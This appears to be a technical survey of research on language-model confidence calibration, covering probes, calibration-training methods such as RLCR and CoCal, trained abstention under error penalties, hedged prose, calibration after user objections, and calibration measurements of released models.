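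None of this shows that the signal is general, because the researchers trained and tested these probes on the same kind of forecast. Much of the signal may also depend on the question rather than the reasoning. In Eternis-Forecaster, a probe ranked the forecasts about as well at the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned, as it did later. The model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when one of the supplied news articles contained the answer and on 26% to 33% when none did. A probe could rank forecasts partly by detecting such an article, which wouldn't help on algebra problems. When the researchers applied the probe to questions from two other news outlets, it was still better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, though its ECE rose to 0.14 on Al Jazeera questions.

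The mathematics test involved a modest change of task. The researchers trained the probes on about 4,000 problems from the MATH collection and tested them on 145 harder ones from the AIME and the AMC, another American competition. The probes read the activations just before the final answer. Their high AUROC comes partly from pooling an easier competition with a harder one, since a probe that only recognised AIME problems and gave them lower confidence would already score above chance. After DCPO, the probe still ranked answers better than the alternatives. But the stated confidence, after a correction fitted to other data, had a slightly lower ECE. (The published difference of 0.040 doesn't match the two published scores, though both favour the stated confidence.)

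### Moving a probe to another subject

A direct test for a general signal is to train a probe on one subject and use it on another. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) does this with five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and nine datasets of factual, logical and mathematical questions. Kale first trained a probe on activations recorded after the model had answered, then trained a second predictor to estimate that probe's output from activations recorded before the model answered. The second predictor can therefore give a confidence from the question alone.

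With 500 training examples, the average ECE depended strongly on how far the test was from the training data:

| Tested on | Ordinary probe, before answering | Distilled predictor |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Another dataset in the same domain | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Another domain | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Across domains, more training examples didn't help, and the distilled predictor was sometimes worse than the ordinary probe. Kale concludes that the predictors don't share a universal representation of confidence.

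The failure was larger than a missing signal would explain. Kale balanced the data so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65%, so a constant confidence of 0.5 would have had an ECE of at most 0.15. An ECE near 0.6 suggests that the predictors pushed most confidences towards the wrong end of the scale, as a shift in the activations can do. The predictors could still have ranked right answers above wrong ones after such a shift, but Kale reports only ECE for transfer between domains. His result therefore counts against a signal with a common scale, but leaves open whether the models share a signal that ranks answers.

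Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with ordinary RLVR. They used the answers it gave during that training to train a separate small network, called a companion, to predict from the model's final-layer activations whether each answer was right. Their method, CoCal, leaves the model itself unchanged. They then used the companion on five collections of factual questions without further training. The table also includes a companion trained only on answers from the finished model.

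| Source of confidence | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Factual: ECE | Factual: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after RLVR | 0.339 | 0.723 | 0.612 | 0.612 |
| Stated, after RLCR | 0.105 | 0.857 | 0.354 | 0.666 |
| Stated, after DCPO | 0.139 | 0.831 | 0.483 | 0.624 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.129 | 0.904 | 0.322 | 0.739 |
| Companion trained on the finished model | 0.120 | 0.872 | 0.176 | 0.667 |
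| CoCal companion | 0.096 | 0.896 | 0.104 | 0.726 |

The factual ECE in the two companion rows comes from a version trained with a slightly different target, which is lower for a right answer if the model usually fails that question.

CoCal's ECE of 0.104 on factual questions is low for a network trained only on mathematics. Always giving a confidence of 64%, the model's accuracy on the mathematics tests, would have produced an ECE of 0.33. But the model's accuracy was below 35% on four of the five factual collections, so a companion network that gave low confidence to anything unlike a successful mathematics solution would also look well calibrated. Always giving 32%, the best constant in hindsight, would have produced an ECE of 0.12.

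The AUROC of 0.726 is harder to explain away. It is well below the 0.896 on mathematics, but the AUROC of agreement among answers, which involves no training, fell almost as much. The factual questions were evidently harder to rank by any method, so the companion may have lost little of what it had learned.

Agreement among answers also suggests that the companion's scores may reflect how consistently the model gives the same answer, which is a general property but not the same as being right. The model's word probabilities could reflect this too. The model calculates them from the final-layer activations, and their average over an answer had an AUROC of 0.717 on the factual questions, almost as high as the companion's. On MuSiQue, a collection of factual questions that need several steps, a typical answer agreed with half of the ten samples, yet only 11% of the answers were right. A signal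 of this kind can't identify a mistake that the model makes consistently.

The CoCal companion also did better than the one trained on the finished model, although the two companions had the same design and saw the same questions. This fits the MIT group's hypothesis that confidence becomes more robust if it is learned while accuracy is changing. However, the CoCal companion's training data also contained more wrong answers and came in a different order.

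Ni and colleagues also tested companions on models they weren't trained with. A companion trained with one stage of the RLVR model had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89 on mathematics when used with the other stages. It was better than the stated confidence at all three stages of DCPO training, but less consistently at later stages of RLCR training. All of these models started as the same Qwen3-8B, so their activations probably remained similar. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether unrelated models represent correctness in the same way.

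In the same comparison, RLCR averaged 53.9% accuracy on the mathematics tests, against 63.8% for RLVR. Nearly all of that gap came from four competition sets with 30 to 45 problems each. On the factual questions, the two methods' accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 points.

### Transfer between agent tasks

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, often with tools such as web search. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a calibrator to predict whether an agent would succeed. It uses logistic regression to estimate the chance of success from the agent's word probabilities rather than its activations. The inputs are up to 48 statistics of these probabilities, such as how they change from step to step.

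| Trained on | Tested on | ECE: transferred | ECE: trained on the test's own task | AUROC: transferred | AUROC: trained on the test's own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| Seven datasets | GAIA | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

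On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro ranked the agent's answers as well as one trained on the exam itself, but its ECE was 16 times as high. This is consistent with a shared signal on the wrong scale, although the signal was weak, with an AUROC of 0.645. When the calibrator was trained on SimpleQA and tested on GPQA, the ranking got worse too, so some of what it had learned was specific to factual questions.

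GAIA tests planning and tool use on open-ended tasks. Calibrators trained on a single domain had an ECE of about 0.26 and an AUROC of 0.62 on it. Training on all seven datasets, which range from trivia to mathematics, more than halved the ECE but raised the AUROC only to 0.647. Varied training data therefore seems to help mainly with the level of confidence, as the theory of calibration across several domains would suggest. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the calibrator trained on all seven datasets had the lowest ECE of any method on GAIA, but its Brier score of 0.245 was barely better than the 0.25 from always stating 0.5. A calibrator trained on GAIA itself had a better Brier score and AUROC.

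### What a probe can establish

A successful probe shows that researchers can extract information about correctness from a model's activations, but not that the model uses this information when it states its confidence. In GLM-4.5-Air, some of the information evidently wasn't reflected in the stated confidence. To show that a model does use the signal, researchers would have to alter the activations along the probe's direction and check that the stated confidence changes accordingly. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on random labels and on shuffled activations, and these performed near chance. These controls show that the original probes found a real pattern, but the pattern could still be the question's difficulty or subject.

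A failed probe is also weak evidence that the signal is missing. Kale trained linear probes and small neural networks on 600 examples, using the same activations, taken after the model had answered factual questions. The linear probe had an ECE of 0.10, and the networks had 0.33 and 0.39. The networks had the same information and could represent more patterns, so they failed because of too little data or unsuitable training. Likewise, a probe may fail on a new subject because it learned a poor way of reading a signal that is still there.

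It is also unknown whether calibration training changes the model's internal signal of being right or only the confidence it reports, a question Sarfati and colleagues leave open. The probe's AUROC on competition mathematics was 0.894 before DCPO and 0.929 after it. But the two models were given different prompts, and the DCPO model's reinforcement learning had included some of the problems used to train its probe.

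### Which explanation fits best

There is little evidence that models have a single signal of being right, with one scale for every subject. Kale found that probes were poorly calibrated after moving from one domain to another, whereas a single signal should keep them well calibrated. The agent calibrator that moved from MMLU-Pro to Humanity's Last Exam kept its ranking but lost almost all its calibration.

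The results better fit a weaker claim, that models seem to have a general signal of how settled they are on an answer and calibration training can teach them to report some of it. After training on mathematics alone, RLCR's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67 on factual questions, compared with 0.61 after RLVR. Lowering confidence equally on every answer can't produce that gain. But agreement among ten sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.74 without calibration training, so the stated confidence still left out information that repeated sampling could recover.

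Habitual confidence is still the simplest explanation for much of the fall in ECE on unfamiliar tasks, since giving every answer the same well-chosen confidence often works nearly as well. Reliance on task-specific cues probably explains some of the drop in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as in the move from SimpleQA to GPQA. A developer who uses a calibrated model in a new subject can therefore expect its confidence to rank answers somewhat better than chance, but will need results from that subject to learn how often answers given a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

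## From a stated number to reliable behaviour

A model can answer a question even after its reasoning has concluded that it should not. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3 a school mathematics question about two people's salaries and told it that it would lose 5 points for a wrong answer. In its reasoning, the model described the question as ambiguous and "I don't know" as the safest reply, but it then gave a number, which was wrong.

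The MIT group's claim extends to behaviour only if a model that learns to state good probabilities also abstains when it should, hedges in ordinary prose and stays calibrated over a conversation. The direct test is to train the stated probabilities without rewarding these behaviours, then check whether the behaviours appear. Most of the experiments below train the behaviour itself or use a second system to produce it. Two of them apply an outside rule to an RLCR model's stated confidence, because they use RLCR as the baseline for a rival method. None tests whether an RLCR model abstains or hedges on its own, or how it behaves over a conversation, though other groups may have run such tests.

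Two experiments described earlier offer some indirect evidence. Jang and colleagues trained a model only on its stated confidence, and it checked its work more often. Chandak and colleagues trained a forecasting model with the RLCR reward, and it often wrote "Unknown", but it probably did so on some questions it could have answered.

### When to answer

Under the selective-answering rule given earlier, a threshold of $t$ suits a test that deducts $t/(1-t)$ points for an error, or 3 points at $t = 0.75$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of $(p-t)/(1-t)$, which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$.

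We can measure such a policy by its coverage, the share of questions that the model answers, and its precision, the share of those answers that are right. With a threshold of 0.75, Model B from the worked example has 90% precision at 50% coverage. Model A's confidence is always 0.6, so a user can only accept all of its answers, at 60% precision, or none.

The rule depends on the level of confidence as well as the ranking. On the harder test described earlier, Model B still ranked its answers fairly well, but only 30 of its 50 confident answers were right. With a threshold of 0.75, it would give all 50 and score $30 - 3 \times 20 = -30$, whereas abstaining from every question would score 0. But some calibration errors do no harm. If an answer has a 0.85 chance of being right and the model states 0.95, it still answers, as it would have if it had stated 0.85.

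### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers usually test models without deducting points for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why confident falsehoods persist. The argument starts with pretraining, where a model learns to predict text. If nothing in the training data lets the model distinguish a false statement from a true one, it will produce some false ones, just as a classifier makes errors on cases it can't tell apart.

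Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards. They argue that adding more hallucination tests isn't enough, because the main benchmarks would still reward guesses. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, explains the new scoring in a talk with the same title, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The test sets a target confidence, with larger deductions for errors at higher targets, and the model should say "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below the target. He calls this behavioral calibration. Even a tiny deduction would discourage blind guessing. Abbott's sceptical blog post, *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI*, quotes OpenAI's example of a model that guesses someone's birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being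 right. Such a guess loses points on average if the deduction for an error is more than 1/364 of a point.

One objection is that models may ignore the target. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 models from 2024 and 2025 that an error would lose them up to 100 points, and most still abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, though a few abstained more often on GPQA. But these models were trained and tested in the way the proposal is meant to change. New scoring would give developers a reason to train models to abstain, and a sentence in a prompt can't replace that training.

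Training with stated penalties may not be enough either. In another experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with a penalty that varied at random between 0 and 10 points and appeared in the prompt. The model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across separate models that were each trained with one fixed penalty. It also did slightly worse than a model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average. It had mostly learned one level of caution for all penalties. This was one training run with a small model, so better methods may achieve more. A model that states a probability avoids this problem, because someone else can apply whatever threshold the situation requires.

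### Stated confidence against trained abstention

The fixed-penalty models can also be compared with RLCR. Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, changes only the reward in RLVR: a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$. They trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B, an Alibaba model with about 4 billion parameters, on the harder problems in the MATH collection and tested them on 2,538 further problems. They also trained an RLCR model and accepted its answers only when its stated confidence reached $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

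The table gives percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The scores, calculated from these percentages, are points per 100 questions.

| Cost of an error | Threshold | RLCR with threshold: right / wrong / abstained | Trained abstention: right / wrong / abstained | Score: RLCR, no threshold | Score: RLCR with threshold | Score: trained abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
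| 1 | 0.50 | 87.3 / 7.4 / 5.3 | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1 | 77 | 80 | 81 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.2 | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2 | 66 | 69 | 74 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.3 | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0 | 32 | 52 | 56 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 42.7 / 2.6 / 54.7 | 62.9 / 2.8 / 34.4 | −24 | 17 | 35 |

RLCR's stated confidence is useful here. The model is right on 88.7% of problems when it answers everything. If it always stated a confidence of 0.887, the rule would accept all its answers at the three lowest penalties for a wrong answer and none at the highest, for scores of 77, 66, 32 and 0. Its actual confidence adds about 3 points at the two lower penalties and 17 to 20 at the two higher ones, so it must carry information about individual answers.

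Training the model directly to abstain still scored better than applying thresholds to RLCR's confidence, at every penalty for wrong answers in the table. This is partly because RLCR's confidence was slightly too low in places. About 41% of its answers had a confidence between 0.83 and 0.91, and 92% of those were right. With a penalty of 10, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right exceeds 91%, so accepting these answers would have raised the score from 17 to 23. Answers with a confidence between 0.50 and 0.67 were right 80% of the time, and accepting them with a penalty of 2 would have raised the score from 69.3 to 72.5, compared with 73.7 for trained abstention. Adjusting the thresholds could therefore close most of the gap at a penalty of 2, but only a third of it at a penalty of 10.

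Mohamadi and colleagues point out that RLCR and trained abstention would make the same decisions if they produced the same answers and RLCR's confidence were perfectly calibrated. They suggest that trained abstention does better in practice because the model only has to learn whether an answer falls above or below one threshold. But the comparison also sets one RLCR model against several specialists, each tested at the error penalty it was trained for. A developer who knows in advance how serious an error would be may prefer a specialist. If that varies between users, a single model that states its confidence can serve them all.

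This comparison doesn't test whether RLCR's confidence is useful in a new subject, because the training and test problems come from the same collection. Mohamadi and colleagues report modest transfer for models trained to abstain. Models that learned to abstain on one set of medical exam questions also answered fewer questions and made fewer errors on another set.

Rewarding abstention can also make a model abstain too often. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain on every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training, then fell back to about 10%, while the model continued to abstain on more than 95% of hard ones.

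### Confidence as a signal to stop

The other outside rule determines when a model should stop reasoning. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called RLCM. At several points in a solution, the model is made to answer immediately, several times, to measure how often it is right. A probe estimates this fraction from the model's activations. The reward includes the probe's average estimate at points where at least half of the forced answers are right, minus its average estimate at the other points.

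The rule saves computation by ending the reasoning once confidence is high enough to trust the answer, or has stayed so low that the problem is probably beyond the model. The researchers set both thresholds with a statistical procedure that limits the error rate. On problems from the AMC competition, the models trained with RLVR, RLCR and RLCM all stayed within the limit. But RLCR's model stated only a few different confidence values, so small changes in the target either had no effect or made accuracy jump. RLCM allowed finer control and used fewer tokens at similar accuracy.

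RLCR also did badly outside mathematics in this study. Its ECE was 0.22 on programming, 0.40 on logic questions and 0.52 on GPQA, compared with 0.13, 0.15 and 0.05 for a probe on the RLVR model. RLCR's accuracy on GPQA was 17.3%, compared with 36.0% for RLVR. Blind guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of the RLCR model's answers may have been in a form that the grader couldn't read. The Cohere group's 30B model also lost accuracy on GPQA after RLCR. Weighting votes by RLCR's confidence slightly lowered accuracy, whereas it helped in the MIT experiment.

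### Training the ranking

Selective answering also improves if training makes right answers rank above wrong ones, even when the model states no number. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, do this with a method called CAPO. Their measure of confidence is perplexity, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to each word that it writes. For each pair of a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, let $\Delta$ be the average log-probability per word of the right attempt minus that of the wrong one. CAPO minimises

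$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta/\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is a constant, 0.5 for the larger of their two models. The training signal is stronger for pairs in the wrong order. A pair with $\Delta = -0.5$ counts about 2.7 times as much as one with $\Delta = 0.5$. Ordinary RLVR also pushes $\Delta$ up, but it gives every pair the same weight, however badly or well the model already ranks it.

The researchers used CAPO to train mathematics models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. On the 2025 AIME competition, the smaller model had an AUROC of 0.78 after CAPO and 0.63 after RLVR, and the larger model had 0.79 and 0.54. Accuracy was about the same as with RLVR or better. They then varied a threshold on perplexity and plotted precision against coverage for six mathematics tests. CAPO had higher precision than RLVR at the same coverage, but they report this only as curves, so the size of the difference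 is hard to state.

The AUROC figures can't show how well a threshold would work, because they compare attempts at the same question. Suppose a model's right attempts have a confidence of 0.4 and its wrong ones 0.3 on one question, while on another they have 0.8 and 0.7. The AUROC is perfect on both, but a threshold of 0.5 would reject every attempt at the first question and accept every attempt at the second, including the wrong ones. The precision curves are better evidence because they apply a threshold across questions. But perplexity isn't a probability of being right, so a user can't set the threshold just by deciding how bad an error would be. They also need a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The model also doesn't abstain by itself.

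### Putting doubt into words

Most chatbot users read sentences, not probabilities. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale and Google use two stages to put a model's confidence into words. They first train the model to put a confidence number on each sentence. A separate model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, then rewrites the text with hedges that match the numbers.

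They mainly want the stated number to match the model's own consistency, meaning how often it makes the same claim when asked repeatedly. They call this faithful calibration, and it differs from calibration in the sense used so far. If a model gives the same wrong date for a battle in ten out of ten samples, a confidence of 1.0 is perfectly faithful even though the date is wrong. The reward also includes smaller terms for correctness and ordinary calibration.

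The "metacognitive feedback" in the title is a second judgement. The model predicts what share of its confidence numbers are faithful, and this prediction $F_{\text{pred}}$ is compared with the measured share $F_{\text{gold}}$ to give

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2.$$

If an attempt is more faithful than the group's average, the training algorithm multiplies the attempt's faithfulness advantage by $1+Z$. Suppose two attempts each have an advantage of 0.2 and a measured share of 0.9. If the model predicts 0.9 for one and 0.2 for the other, their advantages become 0.40 and about 0.30. Training therefore favours the attempt whose share the model predicted more accurately.

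The researchers trained on 2,000 factual questions and tested on ten datasets, including some on mathematics and science. The scores below measure faithfulness, where 1 is perfect.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning without the second judgement | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With the second judgement: numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| With the second judgement: hedged prose | 0.82 | 0.83 |

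Converting the numbers to words lost almost nothing. Human judges also preferred the hedged prose to prose from an earlier fine-tuning method about 96% of the time, on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. A trained number therefore looks like a good basis for hedging, even in subjects far from the training data. This doesn't show that a model would hedge without being asked, because the second model was told to add the hedges.

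Faithful hedges also tell readers how likely an answer is to be right only as well as the model's consistency predicts correctness. When Liu and colleagues compared consistency with correctness, the Brier score after training was 0.19 for Qwen and 0.26 for Llama. Llama's score is worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would get, so readers couldn't treat its hedges as calibrated odds of being right.

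The RLCM experiment comes closer to testing spontaneous hedging, because its reward had no term for wording. Wang and colleagues counted phrases such as "wait", "perhaps" and "I don't know" in the models' reasoning on the 2025 AIME. RLVR sharply reduced the phrases that signal self-correction, while RLCM kept all types close to their original frequency. But RLCM trained on a probe's confidence, not a stated number, and the researchers didn't check whether the phrases appeared at the steps most likely to be wrong. Users also normally rely on the final reply, which is separate from the reasoning.

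### Confidence after a user objects

A conversation can change a model's answers as well as its confidence. Suppose a user objects to all 50 of Model B's confident answers, and the model replaces 15 of its 45 correct answers with wrong ones while still stating a confidence of 0.9. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, so its stated confidence is now 0.3 too high.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measured this effect. They asked three models factual and science questions, replied with a message that tried to persuade the model to change its answer, and calculated the ECE separately for each turn. These are the results for stated confidence:

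| Model | TriviaQA: first → second turn | SciQ: first → second turn | Natural Questions: first → second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 → 0.42 | 0.15 → 0.32 | 0.42 → 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.44 → 0.58 | 0.20 → 0.35 | 0.34 → 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.26 → 0.31 | 0.15 → 0.20 | 0.48 → 0.47 |

Calibration got worse in eight of the nine cases. Before the objection, the probability Llama assigned to its own answers was better calibrated than its stated confidence, but the ECE of that probability on TriviaQA rose from 0.06 to 0.26 after the objection. Llama changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse. Even among conversations where its confidence rose, 23.7% on average went from a right answer to a wrong one.

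These results show that good calibration on a first answer can disappear after one message. The models had no special calibration training, so an RLCR model might respond differently. But RLCR doesn't directly train a model to avoid this problem, because it uses single questions and the model never has to reassess an answer after someone disagrees.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose MTCal, which leaves the model unchanged and trains a probe on whole conversations to predict the accuracy of answers with similar confidence at the same turn. For Llama on TriviaQA, it reduced the ECE after the objection to 0.02. The Brier score over the whole conversation improved much less, from 0.22 for the model's own probabilities to 0.20, so the probe mainly corrected the level of confidence. A second method, ConfChat, combines the probe's confidence with the model's probability for each candidate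 word, taking the first turn into account, to influence which words the model chooses. Zhang and colleagues report that this makes answers more accurate under persuasion. Calibrated confidence changes what the model says in this case only because the researchers built it into how the model chooses words.

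## Released models and the limits of the measurements

Most of the training experiments used small open models that few people rely on. Studies of widely used models show how closely stated confidence matches accuracy in practice, although they can't show what calibration training contributes. They also reveal measurement problems that also affect the training experiments.

### Too sure on hard questions, too cautious on easy ones

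Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, committing in advance to a set of analyses. Stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on logic questions from the American law-school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and school reading questions, which were easier, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

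Those question sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built a test called LifeEval that varies only the difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model predicts the age at death and states the chance that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual chance. Confidence averaged 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the actual chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the actual chance was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and it appears whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

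| LifeEval | Chance of success | Average confidence | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.73 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (one of the six) | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The slope measures how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty. For a model that makes good predictions, it is near 0 if confidence follows the actual chance and near 1 if confidence never changes. Claude Haiku 3 therefore behaved almost like a model that always states the same confidence.

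Calibration training doesn't seem to remove the hard-easy effect. For the MIT group's HotpotQA-trained model, the gap in confidence between SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA corresponds to a slope of about 0.8. The comparison with LifeEval is rough, though, because the tests are so different.

The reasoning models had much lower ECE on LifeEval at nearly the same accuracy, so making fewer mistakes can't explain the difference. But a model that can recall roughly how lifespans are distributed can calculate the probability it needs to state, and no such calculation is available for estimating whether it has recalled a name correctly. The study also provides little evidence about abstention, because Michael and colleagues dropped 54 hedged replies such as "maybe" and kept only the questions that every model answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 law-school questions.

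### Whether the confidence is worth using

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) scores confidence by how much it helps in deciding when to answer. Its behavioral alignment score is $q$ for a right answer stated with confidence $q$, and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. This is the formula of the Brier-log hybrid reward described earlier, and it gives equal weight to every confidence threshold for answering. Always abstaining scores 0, while a wrong answer scores −0.19 at a confidence of 0.5 and −3.6 at 0.99.

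A base-rate predictor with accuracy $a$ would score

$$a + (1-a)\ln(1-a),$$

which is never negative. The table compares this with the actual scores of four of the 12 models. MedQA is a multiple-choice medical exam, and AIME here means the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | SimpleQA: actual | SimpleQA: base rate | MedQA: actual | MedQA: base rate | AIME: actual | AIME: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
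| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.48 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.66 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −1.30 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −5.06 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.55 | −3.81 | 0.00 |

All 12 models scored above 0 on MedQA and below 0 on SimpleQA. Averaged over all thresholds, a user who followed any model's confidence on SimpleQA would have done worse than one who ignored the model. On MedQA, the high scores mostly reflect high accuracy, since giving the same confidence on every question would have scored nearly as well. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B beat that baseline by more on AIME, but with only 60 problems, those leads could be due to chance.

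### Reasoning training and "I don't know"

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of model that share a base but had different later training: ordinary chat models, models trained to imitate long reasoning written by a stronger model, and models that had both that imitation training and reinforcement learning. None of this training is described as rewarding calibration. The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 is looser, because R1 isn't a direct continuation of V3.

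| Model | AIME: accuracy | AIME: ECE | GPQA: accuracy | GPQA: ECE | SimpleQA: ECE | Questions not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, chat | 11.3% | 0.76 | 35.8% | 0.47 | 0.63 | 1,136 |
| with imitation | 46.7% | 0.34 | 54.0% | 0.24 | 0.72 | 102 |
| with reinforcement learning | 57.7% | 0.22 | 56.1% | 0.23 | 0.71 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, chat | 9.7% | 0.75 | 39.4% | 0.41 | 0.62 | 2,492 |
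| with imitation | 65.7% | 0.24 | 62.6% | 0.22 | 0.70 | 76 |
| with reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 0.18 | 63.6% | 0.17 | 0.62 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3, chat | 23.0% | 0.57 | 48.5% | 0.35 | 0.52 | 480 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0% | 0.14 | 68.7% | 0.08 | 0.32 | 81 |

ECE fell sharply on mathematics and science but mostly rose on SimpleQA in the smaller models. The last column shows refusals on SimpleQA and a second factual test, FreshQA. The 32B chat model declined to answer about half of the questions and the reasoning versions almost none, yet the reasoning versions' accuracy on SimpleQA was less than two points higher. In the Qwen models, the refusals disappeared with imitation training, and reinforcement learning then changed little.

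The ECE figures for SimpleQA cover only the questions that each model attempted, so they can rise just because a model stops declining hard questions. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reuses these data and reports ECE on the factual questions that all the models of one size attempted. At 14B, ECE still rose, from 0.60 to 0.69 with imitation and 0.68 with reinforcement learning. At 32B, it went from 0.59 to 0.64 with imitation and back to 0.60 with reinforcement learning. So the 14B model's calibration did get worse, while most of the rise in the 32B model's SimpleQA figures came from answering questions that it used to decline. The two papers share data and some authors, so they count as one piece of evidence.

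AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark, provides similar evidence. It includes questions with missing details, false premises or out-of-date information, and Wu and colleagues cite it as showing that reasoning fine-tuning can make models worse at abstaining.

### Why released models can't settle the question

A new model differs from its predecessor in its training data, size, instructions and reinforcement learning all at once. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors on SimpleQA than o4-mini, for example, but that comparison isn't enough to identify which change was responsible. Even if a developer disclosed a calibration reward and reported fewer confident errors in a system card (its report on tests of a new model), the improvement could come from better knowledge, web search or a reward for saying "I don't know".

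In the Qwen comparison, reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered the 32B model's ECE on GPQA from 0.22 to 0.17, with accuracy almost unchanged. Someone who saw only the finished model might have attributed the improvement to a calibration reward. To isolate the effect of such a reward, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model that differ only in that reward.

### The same model, asked differently

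The way researchers ask for confidence can change the result as much as training does. Wu and colleagues tried four methods on SimpleQA. In direct elicitation, the model gives an answer and a confidence together. In self-reflection, it gives the confidence in a second step. In the top-three method, it gives three candidate answers with a probability for each, and the researchers keep the most likely one. The fourth method combines self-reflection with the top-three method. The table gives behavioral alignment scores.

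| Model | Direct | Self-reflection | Top three | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.66 | −0.61 | −0.22 | −0.31 |
| Grok-3 Mini | −0.86 | −0.92 | −0.50 | −0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | −2.05 | −0.25 | −0.54 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | −3.60 | −0.61 | −2.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.86 | −0.94 | −0.42 | −0.91 |

GPT-4o-mini rose from last with the direct prompt to third with the top-three prompt, while Grok-3 Mini dropped from second to fourth. Accuracy and the ranking of answers by confidence stayed largely the same, so the top-three prompt mainly lowered confidence. One likely reason is that the model has to divide its probability among rival answers.

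A different prompt can therefore have an effect that looks much like calibration training. Part of RLCR's advantage in the MIT experiment could come from the prompt, because only the RLCR model wrote an analysis of its doubts. In the CREDO experiments, where both models wrote such an analysis, RLCR still had the lower ECE on unfamiliar subjects, but by a smaller margin than in most of the other experiments.

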